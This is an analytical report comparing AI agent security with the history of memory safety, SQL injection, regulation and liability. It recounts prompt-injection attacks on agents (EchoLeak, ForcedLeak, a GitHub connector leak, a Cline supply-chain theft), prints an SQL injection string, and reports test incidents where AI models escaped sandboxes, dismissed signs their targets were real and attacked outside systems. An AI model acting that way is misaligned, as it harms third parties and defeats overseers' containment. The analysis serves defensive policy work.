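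Accounts of how Windows XP Service Pack 2 began disagree. Todd Wanke, who led the project, says in *Programming Windows* that the first plan was simply to enable the firewall and ship. He dates an early conversation about it to June or July 2003, yet remembers that Blaster "had just hit". ITPro Today's *Windows XP Service Pack 2 with Advanced Security Technologies Review* credits Slammer with changing the plan that summer, although Slammer had appeared about six months earlier. If Wanke's dates are right, Microsoft was already considering the firewall change when Blaster arrived, and the worm mainly sped it up.

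ITPro Today adds that Microsoft was preparing many security improvements for Longhorn, the next version of Windows, which went on sale as Vista in early 2007. Any that Microsoft moved into the service pack reached users up to two and a half years sooner. Address randomisation did not ship until Vista.

Better emergency procedures helped before the new defaults did. eWeek's *Sasser* quotes a Microsoft official as saying that recovery took 38 days after Blaster and five days after Sasser, a worm that struck in April 2004. The new defaults cannot explain the difference, because the service pack came out four months after Sasser. Microsoft had written its incident response plan because of Slammer, according to its *Sasser worm anniversary MSRC learnings* (2005).

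### Heartbleed

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the C library that a large share of web servers used to encrypt traffic. A missing length check let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. A memory-safe language would have prevented it.

OpenSSL's developers had few resources. OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed* describes a team of 11, ten of them volunteers. The project received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to The Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response* (2014). That announcement, made 17 days after the disclosure, cited Heartbleed as the reason for a multimillion-dollar fund backed by Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. The fund was to pay for full-time developers, audits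 and testing.

Heartbleed promptly led funders, who openly cited it, to pay for better maintenance of the C code. A later case study by Walden, summarised in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), found that OpenSSL adopted more of the recommended practices and simplified its code. Two groups made their own versions of the library, LibreSSL and BoringSSL, and kept them in C.

They had little else to choose from. Java had its own encryption code, but a web server written in C could not easily switch to it. Rust 1.0 was a year away, and Rustls, an encryption library written in Rust, dates from 2016 (Birr-Pixton, 2026). *Preparing Rustls for Wider Adoption* (Aas, 2021) still described encryption libraries as usually written in languages like C.

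Switching from OpenSSL to Rustls has since become much easier. *Security-Sensitive Industries Move to Memory Safety* (Aas, 2024) reports that the financial technology company FIS needed only a few hours of engineering time to switch its web server, because a compatibility layer let Rustls replace OpenSSL. But by then Heartbleed was ten years old and no longer gave managers a reason to hurry. ISRG, the non-profit that funds work on Rustls, was still working with organisations that had put Rustls on their roadmaps (ISRG, 2026).

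### A ready fix and someone to ship it

| Incident | Main decision | Time after the incident | Protection ready to ship | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Creation of CERT | Weeks | No | Better emergency response |
| Code Red and Nimda, 2001 | Gates memo | 4 months after Nimda | Stack canaries | Code review; canaries in the compiler |
| Blaster, 2003 | Firewall on by default | 3 days | Firewall, canaries, non-executable memory | New Windows defaults within a year |
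| Heartbleed, 2014 | Fund for OpenSSL and similar projects | 17 days | No drop-in replacement | Money and audits; libraries stayed in C |

All four incidents caused visible trouble, but only the Windows worms changed a mainstream default. Paying customers lost time and money to those worms and knew to blame Microsoft. The company already had protections and could ship them without asking anyone. After Morris and Heartbleed, responsibility was spread over many organisations or rested on volunteers, and nobody had a finished replacement.

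Both successes came from Microsoft within three years, so they may partly reflect its circumstances at the time. A ready fix should still matter at any company, because even a frightened vendor that decides quickly can't make up years of missing engineering at once. Even under Microsoft's favourable conditions, the full package took about a year. After an attack on AI agents, forecasters should allow days or weeks for a vendor to announce a changed setting, and about a year for changes that risk breaking other software.

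### Hijacked agents

In May 2025, researchers showed that a stranger could file a bug report in a public GitHub project and cause a coding agent to reveal material from the owner's private projects. The agent had access to both through GitHub's connector for AI agents. About a year later, Microsoft cited this attack to explain its support for data-flow isolation in GitHub Copilot CLI, but left the protection off by default. The research began before the attack, as CaMeL had been published two months earlier.

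EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. A single email could make the assistant leak a company's internal data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customer had been affected. As with Blaster, one vendor was responsible, but this time it could protect every customer at once. Blaster had shown the weakness of relying on users to install patches, which was a strong argument for defences that worked on unpatched computers. Vendors of cloud agents face less pressure to build such defences.

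ForcedLeak had a more lasting effect. In September 2025, researchers at Noma disclosed that text in a routine web enquiry could make Salesforce's Agentforce agents send customer records to an outside server. According to O'Reilly, Salesforce's software still trusted the server's address after its registration had lapsed, and the researchers bought the address for about five dollars. Salesforce responded with containment that was on by default, restricting the agents' output to approved addresses. It acted on a researchers' report rather than a known theft. The change was small because Salesforce controlled the product and already had a mechanism for approving addresses.

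Attackers have also caused real harm. In February 2026, someone used stolen credentials to publish an unauthorised version of the popular coding agent Cline that installed another agent on users' machines. About 4,000 people downloaded it before Cline withdrew it. A prompt injection flaw in an AI agent that sorted Cline's bug reports had made the theft possible. Cline removed that agent and changed how it publishes releases. Those steps protect Cline's supply chain but don't isolate the agents its customers run.

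*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) examines 11 attacks on products including ChatGPT, Cursor and Claude Code, and attributes nearly all of them to poor control of information flow. Data-flow isolation addresses that weakness directly. But an attack can work on a real product without causing customers any loss, and Microsoft's customers reconsidered IIS because of losses. O'Reilly warns that after companies connect an insecure agent to something valuable, they grow more confident with each day that nothing goes wrong.

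A wave of forged invoices targeting one vendor's assistant would resemble Blaster much more closely. Users would lose money and know whom to blame. The vendor could limit payments to approved accounts fairly quickly, but labeling every source of data its customers use would take longer. It would therefore probably start with the payment rule and add general data-flow isolation much later, if at all.

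### Models that attacked outside systems during tests

Between July and September 2026, several companies disclosed that AI models in cybersecurity tests had reached real outside systems. No outsider had hijacked these models. The cases involved both misconduct by the model and failures of isolation, to varying degrees.

In the case OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, its models were isolated in a sandbox but escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in its only route to the network. They reached the internet and took test data from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

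In four incidents at Anthropic, Claude models that were not properly isolated broke into real systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic at first considered the cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Both judgements can be right, since a better-behaved model would have stopped on its own, but a working network block would have prevented the break-ins even if the model was reckless.

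Anthropic's first review found three such cases in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. That ratio is a poor estimate of how often a connected model would attack a real target, because a run without an internet connection could not have produced an incident.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on for its test, with the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Over 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. This case is the clearest evidence of misconduct because the network settings were working as the testers intended. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed break-ins during their own tests.

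For a forecast, these incidents strengthen the case for containment but provide little evidence about data-flow isolation. Rules that treat outside text as untrusted don't help much when the model itself forms the harmful plan while working on a trusted tester's task. Network limits would have helped in the Anthropic cases, and the institute now advises testers to restrict in advance what a model can affect.

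The incidents also happened in test environments, so developers can respond by fixing their tests without changing their products. Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default in December, more than four months after Anthropic's first disclosure. Microsoft responded to Blaster by announcing a new default in three days, and by that standard the incidents have not yet changed Claude Code.

### Can AI-found flaws replace the worms?

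AI tools now find serious flaws in old software fast enough to disrupt its maintainers' work. In a discussion under LWN's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), the Linux developer Willy Tarreau wrote that the kernel's security team had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. By March 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, at least a tenfold increase. Most were correct, different people had begun to report the same bug, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

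The PHP emergency showed how such discoveries can affect the public. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, which an estimated 70% of websites use, released urgent fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had no reports of mass exploitation.

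AI-found flaws put a different kind of pressure on vendors than Blaster did. Blaster hurt customers, who could switch to another vendor, while AI-found flaws mainly create work for maintainers, who can patch each one, often with help from the same tools. PHP responded with a patch, as Microsoft had before Blaster. Six weeks is too short to rule out a larger change, since Microsoft took two months after Blaster to announce the protections in Service Pack 2.

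The number of reports may also fall. Tarreau suspects that people are clearing a backlog of kernel bugs, finding them faster than programmers write new ones. If he is right, large projects with enough maintainers could get through the next few years by patching, without replacing much C. Small projects are in more danger because, as another developer in the same discussion pointed out, some maintainers lack the time or the wish to use AI tools, but attackers will use them anyway. For those projects, an inexpensive translation into Rust may be easier than continual urgent fixes.

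Automated discovery of attacks on agents may favour guardrails over isolation for a while, because every improvement that OpenAI gets from training against its own attacking model makes it easier to put off a redesign.

According to the blog post that LWN quotes, AI agents will soon break through several layers of sandboxes, kernels and hypervisors in one attack. In OpenAI's July incident, a model got through at least one such boundary. Companies that depend on containment now have a stronger reason to keep the code that enforces it small and to write it in a memory-safe language.

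## Judging the effect of regulation, procurement and liability

The break-even formula for isolation applies when the company paying for protection also bears the full loss from an attack. A software vendor usually bears only part of it. Suppose isolation would cost a vendor $180,000 a year and prevent one attack that would cost a customer $500,000. Together, the two companies would gain $320,000. But if the vendor bears only 10% of the loss, through refunds and lost sales, isolation saves it just $50,000, less than the $180,000 it spends. For a vendor that bears a share *s* of the loss, the break-even loss rises from *L* to *L*/*s*, in this case from $180,000 to $1.8 million. Governments and large customers can give vendors more reason to adopt isolation by requiring protection or by making them pay for more of the harm.

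### Who pays when software fails

Disputed withdrawals from cash machines show how much liability can matter. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. According to Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways too, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that liability affects how well a company spends its security budget as well as how much it spends.

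Software vendors also have a strong reason to ship early. A product becomes more useful as more people use it, and customers find it expensive to switch, so the first successful vendor can keep its lead for years. Anderson therefore considers it rational to release a product quickly and fix it in later versions. Compulsory security can also make a platform less attractive to the developers whose applications bring in users, because it gives them more work. An agent vendor that refused to connect to tools without data labels would face this problem, since it would support far fewer tools than its competitors.

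Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, describe much the same incentives 25 years later. They argue that buyers usually can't choose a less risky product, and that organisations with a choice often decline to pay for one. They also point out that no single vendor controls the specification of C or would receive all the benefit of improving it. The common label format that Microsoft wants for agent tools has a similar problem. Every agent vendor would gain from it, so each has a reason to let another company do the work.

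Buyers might reward a safer product if they could recognise one. Anderson borrows the economist George Akerlof's example of a market with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, where only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an even chance of either will offer $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars won't sell, so buyers learn to expect a bad car and the price falls to $1,000. A company choosing between two AI assistants may be in the same position if both vendors promise strong protection but the isolated assistant costs more and refuses some tasks.

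Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that sellers of security know no more than buyers. It cites a survey by the research firm Forrester in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. The argument fits guardrails well. Claude Opus 5 looked secure until its testers used a stronger attacker, so a vendor with only the first result could have sincerely overstated its product's security. Requiring vendors to publish their own scores would therefore help buyers less than independent tests. Containment is easier for a customer or regulator to demand, because anyone can check whether a sandbox is on by default.

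### A deadline that nobody enforced

US pressure for memory safety began with advice. The National Security Agency (NSA) published an information sheet recommending memory-safe languages in November 2022 and reissued it in April 2023. In December 2023, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from other countries asked vendors to write roadmaps for eliminating memory errors (NSA, *U.S. and International Partners Issue Recommendations to Secure Software Products*, 2023). A White House report also argued for memory safety in February 2024.

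In October 2024, CISA and the FBI called it dangerous for a maker of existing C or C++ products used in critical infrastructure not to have published a memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026. They said the same of starting a new product line in such a language when a memory-safe alternative was readily available. In the revised version, *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), the agencies ask vendors to deal first with the riskiest code, such as code that faces the network or handles encryption, and to show that they are making a reasonable effort to follow their roadmaps. The agencies exempt products whose support will end before 2030, and they describe the guidance as "non-binding". CISA and the NSA repeated the general advice in June 2025 (CISA, *New guidance released reducing memory related vulnerabilities*, 2025).

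There is no reliable count of the vendors that met the deadline. *CISA secure by design 2026*, a set of notes written for a programming-language project, describes compliance as inconsistent and says that CISA had issued no scorecard as of May 2026. That is a weak source, but CISA's own records support it. CISA runs a voluntary pledge for software makers that covers seven security goals, and its *Secure by Design Progress Reports* page states that the agency neither enforces the pledge nor verifies that companies keep it. In June 2025 the page listed ten companies. About half of the titled reports concerned passwords and logins, and none was titled as a memory safety roadmap. Companies could leave out memory safety because CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* lets each signer choose which class of vulnerability to reduce.

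Two roadmaps show how little a vendor had to promise. Adobe (2025) plans to use Rust and Swift for new safety-critical components of its desktop products, and to sandbox the code that reads files in more of those products. It is "exploring ways" to cut new C and C++ in critical parts to a fraction of current levels, but gives no dates. F5 (2026), a network equipment company, published its roadmap on 13 February, six weeks after the deadline. It intends to adopt memory-safe languages "where appropriate" but sets no dates or targets. So even a complete list of published roadmaps would be poor evidence of how much code vendors will replace.

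Google began moving Android to memory-safe languages without this pressure, around 2019, about three years before the NSA's information sheet. Watson and colleagues identify Android 13 as the first release in which most of the new code was in memory-safe languages, and Google released it in August 2022, also before the sheet. Google and Microsoft probably influenced the government more than it influenced them, since their results gave officials something to recommend. The guidance may have mattered more to companies that moved later. Adobe says it designed its roadmap to align with CISA's advice, though it might have taken some of the same steps anyway.

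### From advice to obligation

A purchasing condition puts more pressure on a vendor than advice does, because a vendor that ignores the condition loses a customer. But the customer has to be able to state the condition and check that it is met. Watson and colleagues found no widely used, vendor-neutral way to request even common protections such as stack canaries. They want standards bodies to define terms such as "strong memory safety", so that a buyer could ask for that property and accept either Rust or CHERI as a way to provide it.

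With such definitions, buyers and regulators could tighten their requirements in stages. In one of Watson and colleagues' examples, a smartphone's operating system and network-facing applications would need at least probabilistic protections within five years and strong memory safety within 15. In another, all networking equipment shipped after 2034 would need strong memory safety. Cloud customers could keep running old applications, but only inside sandboxes, virtual machines or similar limits. OpenSSF, a trade group for open-source security, has since published a guide to degrees of memory safety. Its *Announcing the Release of "The Memory Safety Continuum"* cites Watson and colleagues' proposal.

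According to the notes on CISA's pledge, the US defence department's Software Fast Track, launched in 2025, also speeds up security approval for products that follow CISA's principles. If so, a vendor can gain from following the advice even though no law requires it. Advice can also acquire legal force after an incident, when a court has to decide whether a vendor took reasonable care. *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input* (Livesay, 2025) reports that stakeholders saw the agencies' list of bad practices as a possible starting point for a software liability regime.

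For now, a US vendor can defend itself by pointing to its competitors. Watson and colleagues observe that vendors using C with the usual mitigations can accurately say they follow current industry practice. That defence weakens once a few large vendors adopt something better. An AI company could make the same argument today, since no mainstream agent uses full data-flow isolation by default.

Insurers could add pressure by charging less to cover safer products or by refusing to cover risky ones. Watson and colleagues think it will become reasonable for insurers to reward memory safety only towards the end of the period from 2028 to 2037, when enough products will have it. Insurers of AI agents will have little claims history at first, so they will probably favour protections that they can verify easily. Confirming that a company's agents run in virtual machines without internet access is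 much easier than judging whether its data labels are right.

### European law: duties and dates

The European Union has gone further than the United States, with three laws that bind companies. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, the date most companies have been preparing for, according to Morrison & Foerster's *Old Products, New Obligations* (2026). Fines for breaking the essential requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A vendor with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €250 million, which is large enough to affect whether it adds a protection that costs a few million.

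The Act requires products to have an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity based on their risks, but does not tell vendors which architecture to use. Tweede golf (2025), a Dutch consultancy that helps companies adopt Rust, summarises some of the specific duties: ship without known exploitable vulnerabilities, limit the attack surface and reduce the impact of incidents. On reducing impact, the Act refers to exploit mitigations, so a vendor could argue that a C program with canaries and address randomisation complies.

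The Act also requires products to come in a "secure by default configuration", which could matter more for agents. A coding agent installed on a user's computer is probably a product under the Act, and a regulator could ask why its sandbox is off by default. The vendor might answer that approval prompts and classifiers make the default secure enough. An agent that runs entirely in the cloud and that customers use through a browser may fall outside the Act, although other EU cybersecurity rules could apply to its operator.

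Much of this will depend on technical standards, because a product that meets the official standards is presumed to comply. The standards were still in draft when Hugo's *Update on our advocacy for memory safety* (2025) described Tweede golf's attempts to get memory safety into them. Hugo had seen an early draft of the most general standard and thought memory-safe technology would greatly help companies comply. Hugo acknowledges that Tweede golf has a business interest in this. Vendors of large C and C++ products have the opposite interest and can comment on the same drafts.

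One part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) says they must send a warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or within one month for a severe incident. The duty also covers products that were on the market before it began.

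These reports could show how often real attacks on agents succeed, which is the number that matters most to the cost calculation. But companies send them to public authorities rather than publishing them, and a vendor may not regard a successful prompt injection as a vulnerability in its product. If authorities publish totals for agents, forecasters should prefer those totals to benchmark results.

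The EU's AI Act separately requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to achieve an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. Their makers must take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail. A classifier that detects injected instructions could count as such a measure. An assistant that pays a small firm's invoices would probably not be high-risk. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A forecast should not count on the duty having much effect before those dates.

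The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even without proof that they were careless, and it now expressly includes software. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and the directive covers products placed on the market after that date. Courts can consider cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could help someone who sues.

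The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes. A family might have a claim if a hijacked agent deleted its photographs. The business owner who loses $1,200 to a forged invoice would not, because the directive excludes purely financial losses, though a contract or another law might still make the vendor or the bank pay. Because the new directive leaves out theft by payment, which is one of the most likely ways for a hijacked agent to hurt its user, it will do little to make vendors restrict payments.

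### What officials ask of AI agents

Official work on agents is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents, including how to limit what an agent can reach. This request for information imposes no duties, but federal agencies do have to select controls for their systems from SP 800-53, NIST's older catalogue of security controls. The Frontier Model Forum considers the catalogue still relevant to the infrastructure around agents.

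NIST's SP 800-53 has included controls for least privilege, process isolation and information-flow enforcement for years, but NIST wrote them for ordinary software. An agency could satisfy them by running an agent in a sandbox with restricted connections, without tracking which email an account number came from. Guidance that applied information-flow enforcement to the text a model reads would be a much stronger sign that data-flow isolation was becoming a requirement.

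David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises putting deterministic limits first, which is still the clearest official preference for isolation. Companies that rely on guardrails can ignore this advice without breaking any rule.

On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). These commitments, the newest in the US, are voluntary, and as Reuters describes them they do not specify how to build an agent. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. They could include design requirements for agents, but they may cover procedures and reporting instead.

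Anderson's account of earlier security evaluations gives reason for caution about auditors hired by the companies they audit. Under an older US scheme, the government evaluated the products it intended to rely on. European governments, and later an international scheme called Common Criteria, let vendors pay a commercial laboratory instead, which gave them a reason to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases and found the scheme satisfactory in none of them. Those disputes are not a fair sample of all evaluations, but an AI company choosing its auditor would have the same incentive.

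The Frontier Model Forum names CaMeL as an example of a deterministic control and warns against relying on detection alone. It also says that deterministic controls alone may not balance security and usefulness well, and suggests adding classifiers. The forum's members are AI developers, so its position is a fair indication of what the industry would accept. The forum divides responsibility for agent security among developers, deployers, tool makers, outside services and users. This division is realistic, but it would let each party blame the others after a theft.

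| Text | Legal force | Main date | What it asks for | Isolation of agents by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David C, National Cyber Security Centre | Advice | 2025 | Deterministic limits first | Yes, in general terms |
| Frontier Model Forum | Industry advice | June 2026 | Deterministic and probabilistic controls | Yes, as one option |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Required for US federal agencies | In force | Controls selected for each system | No, only isolation in general |
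| White House commitments | Voluntary | 31 December 2026 | Safety teams and outside auditors | No |
| Product Liability Directive | Liability | 9 December 2026 | Compensation for some kinds of harm | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding | 11 December 2027 | "Appropriate" security and secure defaults | No |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding | Proposed delay to December 2027 or later | "Appropriate" cybersecurity | No |

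The documents that mention isolation for agents are advisory, while the binding EU laws set general requirements that a vendor could try to meet with guardrails. This could change without a new law. If the standards for the Cyber Resilience Act listed a sandbox as part of a secure default configuration for coding agents, most vendors would probably turn one on before December 2027, since it would cost less than arguing that another measure was equally good.

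### The case against an early mandate

Watson and colleagues support stronger requirements but consider premature ones among the greatest risks to memory safety. If a government forces companies to adopt a technology before it is ready, and the projects fail, managers may reject the whole idea for years. The same could happen with AI agents. A 2023 rule requiring the two-model pattern would have written into law a design that could still send the user's money to a forged account. Requiring CaMeL would exclude tasks where the plan has to change partway through.

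Costs can also change faster than rules. Watson and colleagues cite an industry estimate from August 2024 that rewriting a billion lines of code would cost about $1,000 per line. By 2026, AI could translate small, well-tested C programs for around ten cents per line. The two figures cover different work, and large systems without good tests would cost far more to translate. Still, a regulator who relied on the first estimate would have exempted a lot of code that companies can now afford to replace.

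Watson and colleagues warn that companies may put off memory safety indefinitely in the hope that research will make it cheaper. They also note that regulators hesitate to require a technology that few products have, while vendors hesitate to build it until it is required. Announcing a rule years in advance can help with both problems, because vendors then know what they will need and have time to make it work.

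Regulators can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong design by specifying a result instead of an architecture. For example, the Frontier Model Forum discusses a proposal that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A vendor could comply by removing any one of the three. If the rule applied to every assistant, it would ban the one that reads the printing firm's email and pays its invoice, so it suits high-risk uses better than general ones.

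A narrower rule could require ordinary code, not a model, to block payments to accounts the user has not approved. An approved-accounts list, CaMeL and FIDES could all meet that requirement, and an inspector could test it by trying to pay an unapproved account. A rule could also require sandboxes now, since several vendors already ship them by default. It is too early to require general data-flow isolation, because the labelling problem remains unsolved for general assistants.

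## Checking where the comparison with memory safety fails

The delays in adopting memory protections can inform forecasts for AI agents only where the two security problems behave alike. Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with buffer overflows because in both, one channel carries commands and data without separating them. They give the older example of the telephone network, which once sent its control tones down the same line as the caller's voice, so people could forge the tones until the industry moved them to a separate channel.

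The defences also developed similarly. Companies first added protections that stopped most known attacks, and attackers adapted. A stronger design could rule out a whole class of attack, but it cost more. Narisetty and colleagues conclude from the older cases that "detection lost and structure won". However, they looked only at problems that engineers have largely solved. Email providers still fight spam mainly by detecting it, and their filters work well enough for most people. Spam, like prompt injection, depends on what a text means, so the history of memory errors may make a structural solution look more certain than it is.

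### Checking an address and judging a sentence

A processor can check a memory access without any information about the program's purpose, because an address is either inside a block or outside it. But whether an agent should act on a sentence it reads depends on what the sentence means and what the user wants. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise issue 745 on GitLab. The agent finds that the issue depends on another and decides to summarise both. A stranger's text has changed what the agent does, as in a prompt injection, but here the user benefits.

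Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to programs that load new code while running, as a browser does when it opens a page with scripts. Browsers keep track of which site a script came from and limit what it can reach, mostly without judging whether it is harmful. Agents usually have no reliable record of where an instruction came from, and often only the model's training limits what that instruction can do.

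Permissions are also harder to set for an agent. The developer of a phone app can list its permissions once, because the app does a fixed set of jobs. An agent that comments on issue 745 needs permission to write in one comment box, but if the user then asks for a summary, it no longer needs write permission. Software has to work out the new permissions when the agent's input may already contain hostile text.

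These difficulties delay isolation for general assistants much more than for single actions. For example, payment software can check an account number against an approved list as exactly as a processor checks a memory address.

Isolation also removes more functionality than memory safety does. A program rewritten in Rust can do nearly everything it did in C, but an agent under data-flow isolation cannot simply carry out whatever instructions it finds in a to-do list. The closest parallel among the memory protections is the stricter rule on executable memory, which conflicted with how browsers run scripts and took about four times as long as the basic version to reach Windows.

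### SQL injection and its fix

SQL injection may be a better precedent, because it also involves text that a program mistakes for a command. Suppose a company's website lets suppliers look up their invoices. The program pastes whatever name the visitor types into a database query:

```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'NAME'
```

An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` as the name. The first quotation mark ends the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. It looks for invoices where the supplier is x or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the attacker sees everyone's invoices.

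A parameterised query has a placeholder where the supplier's name would go. The database works out what the command does before it receives the name, so nothing in the name can change the command. Given the attacker's text, it searches for a supplier with that text as its name and finds none. In a book on secure systems, Google gives the exact condition for safety: developers control all the code in every query, and outside input enters only through parameters.

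Some programmers tried to filter out dangerous input instead. CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) calls such filters brittle and says attackers can frequently get around them. Attackers get around classifiers for agents in much the same way.

Jeff Forristal documented the first SQL injection exploit in 1998, according to Malwarebytes. MySQL, a popular database, added parameterised queries in 2004, though some other databases already had them. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says attacks peaked around 2010, 12 years after Forristal's report, and that a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

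*Talent Isn’t a Security Strategy*, a post on Unmitigated Risk by an engineer who worked on early versions of Internet Explorer, credits new defaults, safe libraries and automated scanning with fixing SQL injection, rather than the training of every programmer. With a typical web framework, which supplies the standard parts of a website, a programmer asks for a supplier's invoices and the framework writes the parameterised query, so even a programmer who has never heard of SQL injection is protected. Google went further and kept the unsafe interfaces away from most of its programmers, which nearly eliminated the flaw from many of its applications.

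### Why the flaw is still around

In 2023, criminals used SQL injection to steal data through MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The attacks affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, according to figures in Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). SQL injection ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), above every type of memory error.

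David C, by contrast, calls SQL injection "rarely seen" in websites. Both can be right, because MITRE ranks flaws reported in all kinds of software, including products with few users. Its list links only four SQL injection flaws to known attacks, compared with 14 use-after-free flaws.

Some old code still builds queries by hand, and frameworks usually let programmers write their own SQL when they need something unusual. Placeholders can hold values but not table or column names, so programmers sometimes paste those names into the query.

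Cross-site scripting ranked first in MITRE's list. An attacker posts a comment that contains a script, and the website passes it to other readers' browsers, which run it. Websites can prevent this by encoding the comment so that browsers display the script as text. They can also tell browsers which sources of scripts to accept. The right encoding depends on where in the page the text appears, so programmers have many chances to make a mistake. Labels for an agent's data have the same weakness, since one wrong label can let hostile text through.

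Memory safety does nothing about either flaw. As a commenter on LWN points out, PHP and Perl were basically memory-safe from the start, yet websites written in them had many injection vulnerabilities. Isolation could similarly leave agents open to attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

The encouraging part of this history for agents is that a few frameworks protected a very large number of developers. Microsoft's agent toolkit could spread data-flow isolation in the same way, but developers who have never heard of prompt injection won't benefit as long as it is off by default.

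### The NCSC's argument

David C's objection applies to memory errors as well as SQL injection. The argument is that in both cases the computer handles data and instructions differently, so engineers can enforce the difference. David C's example is memory tagging, but non-executable memory fits the argument better, because tags only check that a pointer belongs to its block. A language model doesn't handle data and instructions differently, so training, marking and detection are all attempts to add a distinction the technology lacks.

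David C therefore prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Developers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program. If they can't fix it in a model, they have to limit what the model can do, and they may have to avoid using one where the remaining risk is too high.

David C likes the simplicity of a rule that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. The invoice assistant could then do no more than the sender of each email could. This would stop the theft, but also stop the assistant from paying the printing firm, because the firm has no authority over the user's bank account.

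*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) supports part of David C's argument. Current models convert instructions and data into vectors, or lists of numbers, in the same mathematical space. The paper proves that such a model cannot prevent every prompt injection unless the architecture enforces a separation between the two. But the proof rules out only perfect prevention, so a model could still fail as rarely as once in a billion attempts, which would satisfy most vendors.

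### Replies to the NCSC

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) suggests that developers could build the missing distinction between instructions and data into the model. It describes a technique called ASIDE, which rotates the vectors for data by a fixed amount, so that the word "pay" in an email has a different representation from "pay" in the user's request. The application decides which words to rotate, so an attacker cannot avoid the rotation by rewording the email. But the model still has to learn from training what the rotation means, and no code stops it from obeying rotated text. ASIDE is therefore still a guardrail, though it may be a better one.

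Narisetty and colleagues accept that nobody can enforce the separation inside the model, and propose enforcing it outside. David C also recommends limits outside the model and cites the CaMeL paper, so they disagree more about the comparison than about what to build. In practice, parameterised queries work against SQL injection on almost any website, while someone has to choose an agent's limits for each job. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) criticises existing design patterns for making developers predict all the data an agent will need.

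OpenAI prefers to compare agents with people. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a con artist manipulates an employee. In one example, which worked half the time in testing, an email disguised as a routine message about a company restructuring asks the assistant to send an employee's details to an outside address. Companies expect some customers to deceive their support staff, so they train the staff and also cap the refunds staff can give.

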